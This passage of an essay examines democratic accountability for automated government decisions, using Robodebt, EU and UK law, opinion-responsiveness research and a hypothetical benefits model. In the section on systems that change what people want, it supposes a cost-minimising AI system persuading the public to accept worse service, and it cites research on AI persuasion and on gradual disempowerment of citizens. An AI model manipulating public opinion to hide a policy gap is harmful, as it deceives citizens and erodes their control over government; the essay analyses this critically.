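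The invented benefits agency gives its claimants better odds than that. At threshold A its model stops 29,400 sound claims a year. To keep the sums simple, ignore the claims that reviewers release of their own accord, and suppose that 10 per cent of these people appeal and 80 per cent of those who appeal win:

| People with sound claims that the model stopped | 29,400 |
|---|---|
| Appeal and win | 2,352 |
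| Appeal and lose | 588 |
| Never appeal | 26,460 |

Appeals correct 2,352 cases and leave 27,048 unchanged. A tribunal that never made a mistake would correct only another 588. Appeals also leave the threshold where it was, so the model stops as many sound claims the following year. If the agency moved to threshold B, it would avoid stopping the sound claims of 24,500 people, more than ten times as many as win their appeals.

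An appeal is unlikely to bring that about, because the tribunal decides only whether the claimant qualifies for the benefit. Claimants can challenge their own stopped payments, but not the threshold. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues more generally that an AI system may be at fault in aggregate even where people can, in principle, appeal each decision.

Appeal statistics are a poor guide to how well the system works. Green Left's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal* reported in Robodebt's early days that the tribunal had set aside 960 of 2,699 decisions on welfare debts of all kinds and varied another 132. People who appeal are not a random sample, and these figures leave out the much larger number who paid up or never opened the letter. The figures therefore don't show that the department had a success rate of about 60 per cent or that the appeals system worked,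 though a minister could present them either way.

### Rights to explanation and human review

European law gives people some rights that would have been useful to Robodebt's recipients. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on the third exception, where the safeguards depend on what the authorising law provides.

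A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. A lender had turned down a loan applicant who had a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if the benefits reviewers uphold nearly every flag after 11 minutes with the file, the flag may count as the decision.

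In 2025 the court ruled in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer had a right to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data to reach the result. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might help. A firm that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Under such a rule, a judge in Houston could have examined SAS's calculations even if the teachers could not.

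Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements, even if the decision was not fully automated. It covers a list of high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside it, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A claimant in such a case could still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to simple arithmetic as well as to neural networks.

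Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those that decide on benefits, but did not propose changing Article 86's wording or date. On that timetable, claimants could ask for an explanation more than a year before agencies had to keep the records it would rely on. An agency might also argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

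Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026, organisations can make significant decisions automatically on most lawful grounds, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means. If they set a low standard, a decision could be exempt from these safeguards just because an official pressed a button.

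These rights would have helped the student find out about averaging and get her own debt cancelled, though Carney's applicants did both without them. None of these rights would have required the department to look at anyone else's debt.

### Remedies aimed at the system

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that where the government automates decisions, it should explain the process in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended that a body have the power to audit automated systems, that welfare officials identify tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions and refer them to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish such rulings. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all the recommendations, some only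 in principle.

The new Administrative Review Tribunal opened on 14 October 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). It must publish any decision that its president thinks involves a significant point of law or policy, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The president must tell ministers about systemic problems in its cases. A panel of senior members can also issue guidance decisions, which most other members must take into account in similar cases. Parliament has also revived the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the whole system. The government had defunded the council in the 2015–16 budget, which also launched Robodebt. The council has begun to examine welfare appeals in its *Social Security Issues Paper*.

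Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he described these changes, is confident that together they would have stopped Robodebt, perhaps as early as March 2017. They would certainly have made Carney's ruling much harder to bury. But Kyrou concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by settling the case, as it tried to do in the Federal Court two years later. The changes also depend on someone recognising that hundreds of small cases have a common cause. That cause was easy to recognise with averaging, but a tribunal that heard 2,940 appeals against the benefits agency would see people with different jobs, rents and families, and might never learn that they had all scored just above threshold A.

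A class action deals with the common cause directly and lets people share the legal costs. The Robodebt class action produced most of the compensation people received beyond their refunds. But recipients filed it on the day the government announced the end of income averaging, and the last settlement came almost seven years later. Class actions probably do more to deter the next scheme than to stop the present one. They also work best when everyone has the same complaint and losses that are easy to calculate. They are less suited to people whose benefits arrived three weeks late, because some may have lost a little interest and others their homes.

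GDPR lets EU countries allow non-profit organisations to bring complaints without an affected person asking them to. A welfare charity could then challenge a system on behalf of people who don't know it has harmed them. The UK decided against allowing this in 2021.

Auditors can also check the cases of people who never appeal. They could draw a random sample of the benefits agency's stopped claims, check each one thoroughly, and find that about 65 per cent were sound, a figure the tribunal could not produce from appeals. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes that governments list their AI systems in public registers, as Amsterdam and Helsinki do, and place them under an authority independent of the executive. But the Ombudsman was also independent and still endorsed Robodebt. An auditor needs to draw the sample itself and see the original files, because an agency that misleads an investigator about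 its legal advice may also choose which cases the auditor sees.

All these remedies begin after a system has started making decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that trained representatives of the people affected take part earlier, when the US government buys such systems and sets standards for them. The proposal is modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which for about three decades has recruited and trained patients to advise on matters such as the design of drug trials.

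The Royal Commission found that nobody had consulted outside welfare groups about how Robodebt would affect people. Almost anyone who had combined benefits with casual work could have pointed out that earnings vary from one fortnight to the next. Officials might not have listened, though, since their own lawyers had already raised the problem. The proposal warns of consultation for show, in which representatives attend meetings but do not influence the decision.

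*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) identifies three things people need to contest a system together: the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to independent information. The paper is mainly about private AI companies, but its list fits Robodebt well. Robodebt's recipients could organise once the press and social media had put them in touch, and the tribunal was a separate power. But until the court cases and the Royal Commission, almost all the information about how the scheme worked and how often it lost came from the department.

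### Appeals written by machines

Language models now make it much easier to appeal, because they can explain a letter in plain words, list the documents a claimant needs and draft the appeal in minutes. Much cruder software has already helped people appeal. The Guardian reported in 2016 that DoNotPay, a free chatbot that asked motorists a few questions and wrote a letter for them, had helped overturn 160,000 parking fines in London and New York. Parking fines are simple, however, and the US Federal Trade Commission later acted against DoNotPay for advertising itself as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a lawyer's. Language models can also invent precedents, which can harm a claimant who had a good case.

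Suppose such tools raise the share of people who appeal at the benefits agency from 10 to 60 per cent. If people with sound claims and people with wrong ones use the tools equally, the number of appeals rises from 4,540 to 27,240 a year. This would flood a tribunal that can hear 5,000 a year. It would need more than five years to hear one year's appeals, and a claimant who cannot pay the rent would wait behind thousands of people whose claims were wrong.

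They would also make the stricter threshold more expensive for the agency. Compared with B, threshold A catches 4,000 more wrong claims, which saves £4 million at £1,000 each, but it also stops 24,500 more sound ones. If each appeal costs the agency £300 and 10 per cent of these additional claimants appeal, the agency spends £735,000, far less than A saves. If 60 per cent appeal, it spends £4.41 million, which is more than A saves. The agency then has a reason to move the threshold even if no tribunal orders it to, and the change also benefits people who never appealed.

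The agency could escape this pressure by using its own model to answer the appeals. At £20 each, the same appeals would cost it only £294,000. Both sides would then be using software to argue their cases, and the threshold would stay at A. It therefore matters who decides the appeals and whether they can look at more than one at a time. A tribunal with 27,240 similar appeals could thoroughly investigate a random sample of 200. If about 130 were sound, it would have strong evidence that the model was stopping more good claims than bad ones. It could report this to the minister and to Parliament while giving priority to the most urgent cases.

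## Responsiveness to the public over time

A tribunal can hold the benefits agency only to the law, which may no longer reflect what the public wants. The fourth criterion, continuing responsiveness, is whether policy keeps up with changes in what the public wants. Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971) described a government's continuing responsiveness to the preferences of its citizens, considered as political equals, as a key characteristic of democracy.

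On Pitkin's looser account, representatives act for people when they act in their interest and are responsive to them. Representatives need not react to every change of mood, but they must always be ready to react, and the people they represent must be able to judge and act for themselves. Representatives may go against their constituents' wishes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin would then judge them by the reasons they give. A central bank that raises interest rates despite public anger could pass this test if it explained itself and was prepared to reconsider, though it would do less well on Dahl's definition.

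### Matching opinion and following it

Policy is congruent with opinion if the two match at a given moment, which can happen by accident. Suppose a benefits agency set its opening hours at 25 a week in 2000 and has never reconsidered them. If a survey now finds that most people want 25 hours, policy matches opinion, but the agency would have kept the same hours whatever the survey found.

Another agency always opens for five hours a week less than people want. When they wanted 20 hours it opened for 15, and when they wanted 30 it opened for 25. It has never matched opinion but has followed it exactly. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, sets out the equation that researchers use to keep the two ideas apart:

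policy = α + β × preferences

Here β measures responsiveness, or how much policy changes when preferences change, and α shifts policy up or down by a fixed amount. The first agency has a β of 0 and an α of 25, while the second has a β of 1 and an α of −5.

Even a β of 1 does not establish public control, since an agency may follow opinion only because its director likes to be popular. In Kolodny's terms, the public would then be getting what it wants without having a say.

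### The public as a thermostat

Most research on responsiveness examines whether governments follow the public. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, examined whether the public also reacts to what governments do. In this model, the public's demand for more or less of a policy is the gap between the level it prefers and the level it has:

R = P* − P

R is the demand measured by survey questions about whether the government does too much or too little. P* is the preferred level and P is the actual level. When P rises towards P*, people should ask for less of an increase, much as a thermostat shuts off the heat once the room is warm. Wlezien assumes only that some people want more than others, not that they have an exact figure in mind.

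Suppose the public would be content if the benefits agency stopped 30,000 claims a year for checking. The agency begins at threshold B, tightens it, and then moves to threshold A. In the fourth year, newspapers report that families have lost their homes while waiting for a review, and the public now wants fewer claims stopped.

| Year | Preferred level (P*) | Claims stopped (P) | Demand (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
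| 1 | 30,000 | 16,900 | +13,100 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 25,000 | +5,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 45,400 | −15,400 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 45,400 | −25,400 |

Between the first year and the third, polls would show the public going from wanting more checks to wanting fewer, because the agency had increased checks beyond the level people wanted. That level had not changed, though a pollster might conclude that people had become more lenient.

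People can react only to the policy level they think is in place. If the agency never announces the change in threshold, they may still believe in the third year that it stops 16,900 claims. Their demand then stays at +13,100, when it would be −15,400 if they knew the actual level. A minister who reads the polls and wants to please the public will tighten the threshold again, so greater responsiveness moves the policy further from what people want.

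The evidence suggests that people often can't see what the government's policy is. Wlezien used annual American surveys from 1977 to 1991 to measure net support for more spending, which is the percentage who thought the government spent too little on something minus the percentage who thought it spent too much. Net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points when Congress raised the defence budget by 1 per cent, but the same increase in social spending as a whole reduced net support for more of it by only 0.18 points. People did not react reliably to the budgets of individual social programmes, except for welfare. Wlezien's model also worked less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, where people seemed to notice little of what the government had decided.

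*What moves (spending) mood* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) extended the analysis to 2019 for education, the environment, health and welfare. People again reacted mainly to total social spending. They also asked for less spending when a Democrat was president. So if Congress cut the health budget but raised social spending overall, public support for more health spending might fall. Such broad reactions can guide a government on whether to do more or less in general, but they can hardly guide one agency's decisions, let alone the choice of a threshold that appears in no budget.

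Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* points out that if the public did not react to policy, its stated preferences would be of little use even to politicians who wanted to follow them. Politicians do not always follow the public's preferences, even when they are clear. Wlezien notes that American public demand became gradually more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s. If policy had kept up, demand would have settled quickly.

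### Whose preferences policy follows

Dahl's definition requires governments to respond to citizens as equals. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the ninetieth income percentile, whose household income was about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also recorded which powerful interest groups took sides, and whether the change happened within four years.

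The figures below show how strongly each group's preferences predicted policy, first alone and then with the other two taken into account:

| | Alone | With the others |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

When the other groups were neutral, a proposal had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45 per cent chance if four in five did. The chance was around 30 per cent whether few or many average citizens were in favour. Average citizens still often got what they wanted because affluent people usually wanted the same thing, a pattern Gilens and Page called "democracy by coincidence".

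The same overlap makes the result fragile, because it is hard to separate the influence of two groups that nearly always agree. Bashir (2015) generated artificial data with the same degree of overlap but gave average citizens a real influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. The method still produced an estimate of practically zero in over a fifth of trials. Bashir also found that average citizens got their way on 47 per cent of the 185 proposals on which the two groups took opposite sides. They could have won this often without influencing anyone, because they were more likely to oppose change and most proposals in American politics fail.

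Enns found a different flaw in Gilens's earlier work, which had dealt with the overlap by looking only at proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do have a better chance of adoption at any given level of support. Mixing them with the others can hide the influence of the poor, as in this invented example, which has equal numbers of both kinds of proposal in the middle row:

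| Support among the poor | Adopted, if the affluent like it more | Adopted, if the poor like it more | Adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | none | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | none | 30% | 30% |

In each kind of proposal, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. In the last column, which combines all the kinds, their support seems to make no difference, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. When Enns corrected for it, the estimated influence of people at the tenth percentile of income rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and that of the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

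The correction does not prove that the poor have influence. Enns also simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, and a corrected method estimated the influence of the poor at 0.31 when they had none. The 2014 analysis used another technique, whose results depend heavily on an assumption about survey errors. Enns concludes that these data cannot show which income group the government follows. The data do suggest that it follows the public as a whole at least about as closely as it follows business groups.

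They also do not settle how much the remaining advantage of the rich matters. Gilens had argued that affluent people were twice as likely as the middle class to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this applied to about 5 per cent of the data and some 20 policies. But a count of policies weights them all equally, and one tax reform can be worth more than a hundred smaller measures.

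Studies of other countries find smaller differences than the 2014 figures. *Rich have a slight edge* covers about 3,000 proposals in thirty countries over almost forty years and finds that the rich have slightly more influence. Käppner, Joosten and colleagues examined welfare and redistribution in OECD countries, and found some evidence that governments respond less to the poor but no systematic difference between the middle class and the affluent. Average citizens therefore seem likely to have some influence. The poor may well have less than others, though they are the most likely to need a benefits agency.

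### Preferences that representatives help to form

All these studies assume that preferences exist before politicians respond to them. The political theorist Lisa Disch challenged this in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011). People often form their views on a policy by listening to parties, campaigners and officials. If representatives help form the preferences they later respond to, a high β may mean that the public followed the government.

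The wording of a survey question alone can change what people seem to want. Tom Smith reported in 1987 that Americans were about 39 percentage points more likely to favour extra spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". A politician who wants to cut benefits therefore has a good reason to call them "welfare". In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued that American leaders use polls mainly to find words that will win support for policies they have already chosen.

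Disch argues that people need someone to propose options and draw groups together before they can have any political preference, so there is no purer underlying preference for a government to discover. She does not infer from this that voters are incompetent or that politicians have brainwashed them. She would judge a system of representation by its "reflexivity", roughly how far it provokes and takes up objections and rival accounts of what people want.

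This standard depends on competition between opposing arguments. In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing arguments of similar strength tended to cancel each other out, so people who heard both sides stayed closer to their own values. The circle is much harder to break when only the government's account reaches people, as Robodebt's recipients found in the scheme's early years.

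The thermostat findings limit how far Disch's argument can go. People wanted less defence spending after a large increase, whereas they should have wanted still more if governments simply manufactured support for what they did. Public opinion can evidently move against government policy, at least on matters that people hear about from several sources.

### A government that predicts opinion

Imagine a system that accurately predicts what every adult thinks about every policy. It gives everyone's views equal weight and adjusts policy each week to match them, including thresholds, opening hours and interest rates. It does this without polls, elections or consultations.

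A defender of the system could argue that it avoids two failings of elections, in which one vote has to cover every agency and many people don't take part. The system would include everyone and measure each policy separately. It would also solve the problem with the thermostat, because it would be based on the actual threshold even if the public did not know it.

Politicians already try to predict what voters want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jane Mansbridge's idea of anticipatory representation, in which representatives act on what they think voters will reward at the next election. If a good politician guesses what voters want, it is hard to see why a more accurate guess should be less democratic. Someone who values democracy because it gives people the policies they prefer has little reason to object to more accurate guesses.

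But an election tests a politician's guess, and voters can surprise everyone. Even if a forecaster gives a candidate a 95 per cent chance of winning, the votes still decide who takes office, including the votes the forecaster got wrong. In the imagined system, a person whose views the model predicts wrongly has no way to make them count.

Even with accurate predictions, somebody would have to make decisions. The majorities among Ann, Ben and Cal would still contradict each other, so the system would need a rule for choosing which majority to overrule. Whoever wrote that rule would have real power, and so would whoever decided whether to follow people's first reactions or the opinions they would hold after a month of argument.

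Nothing in the system compels its operators to keep following the public, either. If they excluded one region from the count, policy would stop responding to that region, and its residents would have no vote to object with. Pettit's well-meaning committee had the same fault. The system makes policy correspond to what the public wants without giving the public control over it. It also does not meet Pitkin's requirement that the people represented be able to act for themselves.

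The public could change this by setting the system's rules, auditing its predictions and keeping a practical way to switch it off. The system would then resemble the friend who holds the traveller's passport on agreed terms. It might be a very useful instrument of democratic control, but the control would come from those powers, and the public would need elections or something like them to exercise it.

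### How well models predict opinion

Researchers have begun to build parts of such a system. In *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee trained a language model on the answers that 68,846 Americans gave to the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. They used it to estimate how the public would have answered a question in years when the survey left it out, and the estimates correlated with real results at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.67 for questions the survey had never asked, which are the kind an agency needs to predict answers to when it proposes something new.

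The model was less accurate for people with low incomes and little education, for racial minorities, and for people who supported neither party. *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (2025), by Leah von der Heyde, Anna-Carolina Haensch and Alexander Wenz, found a similar pattern in Germany. When asked to predict how individuals had voted in 2017, GPT-3.5 overestimated support for the Greens and the Left, and was more accurate for typical voters than for unusual ones.

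Averages can hide these failures. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions in the role of thousands of Americans. Its answers were close to real people's on average but varied less. When the researchers estimated how opinions depended on traits such as age and party, 48 per cent of the results differed significantly from those in the real survey.

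Later work has improved on these results. Joseph Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of survey questions and reduced the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46 per cent compared with earlier methods. Joon Sung Park and colleagues did better still for individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model matched a person's survey answers 85 per cent as well as that person matched their own answers two weeks later. Its accuracy also varied less across racial and political groups than that of models given only demographic details. This success came from asking people many questions, which the imagined government was supposed to make unnecessary.

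Today's models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 and would probably predict average opinion better. But they cannot fully make up for missing information about people who seldom answer surveys or write online, and their overall accuracy could be high even if they were wrong about these people. Suppose 40 in every 1,000 adults claim benefits. A system that was wrong about every claimant and right about everyone else would be 96 per cent accurate, but an agency that relied on it would be following the views of people who had never used the agency.

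### Systems that change what people want

The thermostat equation shows why a system that adjusts policy should not also talk to the public. The gap between the policy people want (P*) and the policy they get (P) can be closed by changing either one. Suppose people want the benefits office open for 25 hours a week and it opens for 15. Each extra weekly hour costs £1 million a year, so the agency could give them what they want for £10 million a year. It could also spend £2 million on messages that persuade them that 15 hours is plenty. A system designed to minimise dissatisfaction at the lowest cost would send the messages, and the next survey would show no gap.

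Language models can change people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to take that side in the text and in a survey afterwards.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested deliberate persuasion by having almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The effects could be smaller outside the experiment, because participants may have paid more attention than they would to a government chatbot.

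The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI systems may shape people so thoroughly that trying to identify their democratic preferences becomes incoherent or easy to subvert. Disch would reply that representatives have always shaped preferences. But Disch relies on competition between representatives, which may never start if an AI system sends each person a different private message, because opponents can't tell which claims need an answer as they can with a public speech or poster.

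A ban on persuasion would help, and auditors could enforce it by checking what the system sends. But the ban would not make preferences wholly independent of policy. People who have lived with a 15-hour office for ten years may stop expecting more, even if the agency never mentions it.

### Why governments respond at all

Elections give governments a reason to respond, but governments also have to hold elections and respect the results. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that they do so partly because they need people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

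1. A state depends on people to earn the income it taxes, staff its offices, and serve in its police and army.
2. People can withhold this cooperation, which gives rulers a reason to consider their interests even between elections.
3. If AI systems come to do most of this work, the state can get its revenue and enforce its decisions without most of its citizens.
4. Rulers then have less to lose by ignoring them, and voting and other formal rights may survive on paper while they lose their effect.

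Institutions can become less responsive to the public without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power. Each ministry or company may automate for ordinary reasons such as cost. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence the state, which would depend on them for taxes.

Good evidence supports the second step. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. The non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. They attribute the difference largely to the number of people who took part, and to the soldiers and officials who stopped obeying orders. Pettit's resistant citizens would have much less to withhold from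 a state that did not need their labour.

Oil offers a partial test of the third and fourth steps, since a government that owns an oilfield can fund itself without taxing many people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. This seemed to be partly because their governments could keep taxes low and spend generously, which weakened demands for representation.

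Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many other ways, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised the industry and began to receive the money themselves. That timing fits the argument from dependence quite well, though a historical change can have several causes.

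In an experiment in Indonesia, reported in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler led some people to think of their district's budget as coming from taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and act against it. Citizens who pay little tax have less to withhold from a government, and this result suggests they may also put less pressure on it.

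Norway is the usual counterexample. It already had strong parties, courts and a tax system when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. This suggests that established institutions can survive a large new source of income. However, Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them as nurses, soldiers and civil servants, so its experience shows only that a democracy can cope when the state depends somewhat less on its citizens. No country has yet tested what happens when the state hardly needs them.

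Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most have stopped working, and few could stop an army, yet governments in rich democracies are careful not to offend them because they vote in large numbers. Votes can evidently protect people whose work the state does not need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that votes count because officials and soldiers would refuse to serve a government that ignored them. If that is right, pensioners would lose their protection once the state no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

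The state's dependence on people was never a very democratic safeguard, because it gives a striking train driver far more influence than a disabled person who cannot work. Citizens might replace some of the influence they lose as the state comes to need them less, for example by owning shares in AI companies through a public fund or by using their own AI systems to monitor the government. The state could change the laws behind these arrangements, so they would work best if citizens secured them while the state still needed their cooperation.

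A benefits agency could lose the check that its staff provide early on. If a minister secretly told officials to stop payments in a region that had voted for the opposition, hundreds of people would have to carry out the order, and some would refuse or call a journalist. If a model handled the payments, one engineer could stop them by changing a setting.

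## Overseeing decisions one cannot evaluate

An auditor or journalist could expose that engineer only if they could tell that the new setting was wrong. Evaluating a decision means judging from the reasons and evidence whether it was right. Few overseers can do this for a complex model, and most voters can't do it at all. These voters may be left with blind deference, which roughly means accepting other people's decisions without being able to assess or influence them. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that institutions which expect blind deference leave citizens without democratic control, even if they treat everyone equally.

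### Three kinds of blindness

Lafont's critics had understood "blind" in different ways, so she distinguished three senses. Deference is politically blind if people have no reason to expect the decisions to match what they would have chosen themselves, given their values and the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way. Deference is reflectively blind if people have no reason at all to defer to this particular person or body, and informationally blind if they know nothing about the subject.

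Only informational blindness is compatible with self-government. Someone who knows nothing about pension formulas can leave them to officials who share their priorities. Reflective blindness, which is having no reason to trust a body, rules out control because people then have no reason to expect decisions they would agree with. But people with a good reason to defer can still be politically blind, for example if they think a body is more likely to be right than they are but have no idea whether it shares their aims. They lack control even if they chose to defer and can change their minds. Lafont compares them to citizens who hand every decision to a dictator they can later dismiss.

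Claims about accuracy often leave people unable to judge an institution's political choices. At threshold B, the invented benefits agency could truthfully announce that its model is right about 98.7 per cent of claims. This is only a weak reason to trust the model, because a model that paid every claim would be right about 98 per cent. Claimants cannot tell from either figure how the agency weighs a missed fraud against a missed rent payment, or whether they would agree with that weighting.

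### Between blindness and full endorsement

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, thinks Lafont overlooks most of the possibilities between blind deference and everyone fully endorsing every law they live under. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain because an orderly evacuation is safer for everyone. Patients follow a doctor's advice because it is probably right. Both use their own judgment to decide whose judgment to follow, and voters do the same when they take cues from a party, a union or a newspaper. For Goodin, deference is not blind if people have critically assessed how well the values and beliefs of those they defer to fit with their own.

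Goodin and Lafont both accept deference to the majority when a voter defers because of a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person their way most often. They disagree about a voter who cares about correctness above all and defers because the majority is likely to find the correct answer. Goodin thinks this voter is still taking part in self-government. Lafont replies that people can't make a decision their own without knowing the reasons for it. For example, someone who learns only that it is permissible to edit the genes of human embryos doesn't know whether this is because editing is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the risks, so they can't work out which of their other beliefs have to change.

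Lafont's reply is persuasive for policy decisions, which usually have implications for other policies, but weaker for narrow questions of fact. A voter who learns from engineers that a bridge will bear a lorry has few other views to revise. Goodin also points out that Lafont accepts less than full endorsement in practice. She asks for institutions through which people can demand reasons and reopen decisions they object to. Such institutions help only if someone can at some point tell good reasons from bad ones.

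### Aims for citizens, means for experts

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes relieving citizens of most technical questions. Citizens would choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, precisely enough to guide policy, and the rest of the state would work out how to achieve them. He leaves aims to citizens because people do not generally recognise anyone as an expert on what a society should aim for. People normally rely on others for the means, since few can say what is in their food or how their car works. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017) criticises the proposal for limiting what voters may decide but not what the government may do.

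Christiano at first thought it was enough for the state to pursue citizens' aims, whether or not they could tell that it did. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) abandons this view in response to the philosopher Prijić-Samaržija, and holds that citizens also need reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing their aims and a way to respond when they lose it. They might get this confidence from rivalry among experts. If a party relies on science that other specialists consider seriously deficient, those specialists have a motive to say so, and citizens can notice their objections without understanding the science.

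A lack of criticism from rivals is reassuring only if they can see the information they would need to criticise a decision. Outside experts did not raise concerns about Horizon's error log for years because they did not have it. Christiano also acknowledges that confidence depends on information that affluent and educated people get more easily, and suggests that giving workers more say in their firms would help spread that information.

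A harder problem arises when choosing the means also decides the aims. Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, uses the example of a pandemic. Doctors and economists can describe the choices that a shortage of medical resources will force on people, but citizens have to decide which economic risks are worth taking to save lives. She says citizens also have to decide the priorities behind interest rates. The conflict between aims is visible in these cases, but in an automated system it may be hidden in a technical choice.

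Suppose the benefits agency can choose between two models. Each stops 4,900 sound claims and catches 12,000 wrong ones, so if one meets a ratio Parliament has set between the two, so does the other. People who work irregular hours make about a tenth of all sound claims, or 98,000 of 980,000. One model uses payroll records and stops 490 of their sound claims, a tenth of the 4,900. The other looks for unusual patterns of bank deposits and stops 3,430, but it costs less to run. If an engineer picks it to save money, these people are seven times as likely to lose their income as they would be under the first model.

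Parliament could add the aim that mistakes should fall evenly on different groups, but only if it knew there was a choice to make, which the totals don't show. Christiano's division of labour must therefore require those who choose the means to report any choice that changes who gains and who loses. It also needs someone outside the agency who can notice omissions.

### What a non-expert can judge

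Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice can't settle the disputed question, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can look for about the experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five also exist for automated systems, where some are much weaker evidence.

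A novice cannot judge most premises of an expert's argument, but can still notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other never does. This is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman puts less trust in quick and fluent replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Because a language model is fluent about nearly everything, and its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, a novice can judge very little from its arguments alone.

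Agreement among experts sounds more solid, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. A guru's thousand followers add no support to what the guru believes, because they would believe it whether or not it was true. The weight that a second opinion adds is the ratio

P(second expert agrees, if the first is right) / P(second expert agrees, if the first is wrong)

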